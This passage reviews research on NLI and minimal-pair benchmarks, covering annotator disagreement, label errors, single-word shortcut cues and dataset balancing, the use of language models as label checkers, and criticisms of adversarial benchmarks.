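Some labels are in doubt because people understand the same pair differently. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people differ only through carelessness, their answers should form a single cluster around the right one. For 20% of the pairs, the answers instead formed two clusters, the smaller holding more than a fifth of the weight, and a model that allowed more than one cluster generally predicted held-out answers better. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

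Disagreement also affects scores on ordinary benchmarks. For the MNLI pairs, the new majority answer matched the original label only 71% of the time. BERT scored 82% against the original labels and 69% against the new ones. Some of the mismatch probably comes from converting slider ratings into three labels.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) later tried to separate disagreement from error. Four annotators labeled 500 MNLI pairs and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. Of the 878 labels, 129 were errors, and 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one. Without the errors, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. These rates overstate how common errors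 are in MNLI as a whole, because the pairs come from ChaosNLI, which collects pairs on which the original annotators had agreed poorly.

Annotators would still disagree on labels if a test set left out difficult logical words. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs with 100 labels each to test whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" cause disagreement. These words explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs. In one pair, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. The pair contains none of the words on Choi's list, yet 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

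### Pragmatic readings and templates

One source of disagreement is implicature, a conclusion that listeners draw from how people normally talk rather than from the words alone. "Some students came" usually suggests that not all of them did, but a speaker can add "In fact, all came" without contradiction. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists implicature among ten sources of disagreement. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted about 100 annotator explanations from each of two datasets and put 17 from one and 18 from the other in a pragmatic category. The only larger category was for information the premise doesn't mention.

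Pragmatic readings matter most in template sets, because a template repeats the same disputed reading hundreds of times. In HANS, one disputed template covers 1,000 pairs, a fifth of the non-entailed pairs for its heuristic. In varied text, different interpretations affect scattered pairs and may partly cancel out. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) suggests that its annotators disagreed for a similar reason, since a dataset about a single phenomenon brings out differences that a broad dataset hides.

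HANS labels "Probably the artists saw the authors" as not entailing "The artists saw the authors", which is right if an entailed sentence has to be definitely true, as in the instructions for MNLI. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote a 2006 definition under which a premise entails whatever a typical reader would take to be most likely true. By that definition, "probably" supports entailment, so BERT's 8% on this template may partly reflect the choice of definition. That choice doesn't explain its 0% on subject-object swaps, since "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't make it likely that the artist mentioned the senators.

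The lack of context in template sentences may be less of a problem than it seems. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters the same inferences as single words, sentences and whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They suggest that people use shared default interpretations when they know little about the situation. They describe the experiment as exploratory, partly because longer texts also take more effort to judge.

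### Language models as label checkers

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Tang and Qu tested this practice on sets of minimal pairs. Each pair has two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

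Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs judged by about 20 people each, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs judged by 12. Three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately. When choosing between sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label at least half of the judges had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Because most labels are right, a checker can accept nearly all of them and still agree with the majority on most pairs.

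The checkers' mistakes also favoured other language models. Tang and Qu scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, looking only at pairs whose labels people supported. The models were 18.9 points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Deleting every pair Gemini flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs changed nothing. In a repeat on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points, and deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did.

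Models scored lower on the pairs that people flagged than on the other pairs, by 13.7 points when one person judged them and 21.7 points when the majority of three did. The models that chose between sentences flagged few pairs, but the difference for those was 27 to 30 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the flagged pairs mainly affected the absolute scores.

These grammaticality results probably arise because models trained on similar text rate the same wordings as odd, an explanation that Tang and Qu suggest but didn't test. The results may not apply to NLI, because an NLI label depends on comparing two sentences, and a strong checker may correctly label pairs that a small fine-tuned model gets wrong.

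The same problem could arise in NLI, however, if the checker and the tested model share a shortcut. In UNMASK, Qwen3-32B checks whether a pair is still a contradiction after GPT-4o has removed a cue such as "never". If Qwen also relied on "never", it would tend to reject good edits, and BERT would probably fail on many of the same ones. The accepted edits would then understate BERT's reliance on the cue. Edits that wrongly pass the check overstate it, and it isn't known which effect is larger. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, which would work equally well for NLI.

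### Cues that no set covers

Even with perfect labels, a test set can miss a shortcut that nobody suspected. Naik and colleagues, for example, could find no cause for about a quarter of the errors they read. A model could pass every HANS template and still rely on a cue that appears only in long sentences or conversation. UNMASK searches automatically for a wider range of shortcuts, but it can find only patterns that fit in a line of code.

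AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed diagnostic datasets, which sort examples by linguistic phenomenon, and found no standard list of phenomena to cover and no common names for them. For instance, the English GLUE benchmark has four categories with many subdivisions, while its Chinese counterpart, CLUE, has nine categories with no subdivisions. A score for "logic" on GLUE therefore can't be compared with a score for "negation" on CLUE.

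### Whether any single word should predict a label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, avoid the need for a list of cues by treating every word as one. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because its effect always depends on context. "Amazing" usually signals a good film review, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In a dataset that tests understanding, the probability of each label should therefore be the same whichever word is present:

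*p*(*y* | *x*) = 1/*k*

Here *x* is the presence of a word, *y* is a label and *k* is the number of labels. To find words that break this rule, Gardner and colleagues calculate

*z* = (*p̂* − 1/*k*) / √((1/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the share of the word's *n* occurrences that have a particular label. They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so *z* had to be roughly 5 or more to count. A word that occurs 100 times passes this threshold if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test thus picks up common words with a slight lean, such as "for" and "to" in neutral pairs, as well as rare words like "nobody".

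Models also learn these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label was higher for the first group by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

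Collecting more examples the same way makes an imbalance between labels easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Suppose a word would occur equally often with two labels, but writers discard a share *r* of the examples with one of them. The other label's share of the word's examples becomes 1/(2 − *r*), or 52.6% if they discard one in ten, however many examples they write. Editing examples can help, but Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, the edits should change the label about half the time. The contrast-set edits to BoolQ came close to this and removed most of the single-word cues. The edits to a set of film reviews always changed the label and left the cues about as strong as before.

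The best reply is *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), which argues that a word's correlation with a label doesn't show whether the word matters to the answer. For example, if a dataset's reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "The pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A rule based on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who dislike pizza, but one based on "amazing" fails only when the context reverses its meaning. Writers would have to negate "amazing" about half the time to make it uninformative, and they don't write that way. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are dangerous, and mentions stress tests as one way to apply it.

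Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words doesn't remove every shortcut. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word occurs equally often with both labels. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases and then misread "not very good". Balancing every possible combination of words would remove these cues, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn.

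These objections are strongest against balancing training data. A model doesn't have to learn anything from a test set, so balancing the test set has fewer drawbacks, and it stops single-word rules from raising a model's score. Gardner and colleagues' argument is also a useful warning about stress tests. In HANS, "probably" appears only in non-entailed pairs. This does no harm when HANS is used only for testing, but a model trained on HANS could learn to predict non-entailment from that word alone.

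### The case against adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to replacing ordinary test sets with ones designed to make models fail. They want benchmarks to measure the whole task, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences and discourage harmful social biases, and they argue that choosing examples because current models get them wrong achieves none of these goals.

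The main criticism concerns adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that a particular model fails. If two models each get 80% of ordinary examples right and their errors are unrelated, then on a test made from the first model's errors, the first would score 0% and the second 80%, although neither is better. Filtering can also remove whole phenomena that the model used for filtering already handles. These objections apply directly to Adversarial NLI, but less to HANS and PAWS, whose examples weren't selected by whether a model failed. The NLI Stress Tests fall in between, since their categories come from one model's errors. That model then scored lowest of the six early models on four of the six sets.

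Bowman and Dahl also object to expert-written benchmarks because experts tend to choose phenomena that researchers already study, a criticism that fits HANS well. But they accept that such sets are useful for diagnosing specific failures, and cite the NLI Stress Tests as an example.

Bowman and Dahl require that a benchmark not let models reach near-human scores without the abilities being tested, but MNLI alone couldn't reveal that models were relying on word overlap. Someone therefore has to construct the missing cases, and the results can be reported beside the ordinary score instead of replacing it. Bowman and Dahl also suggest having experts add examples to crowdsourced test sets, which is how contrast sets were made.

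A diagnostic test can also meet their demand for large test sets more easily. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a 40-point gap between two halves of a test, provided that the pairs aren't near-copies of one another, as those from a single HANS template are.
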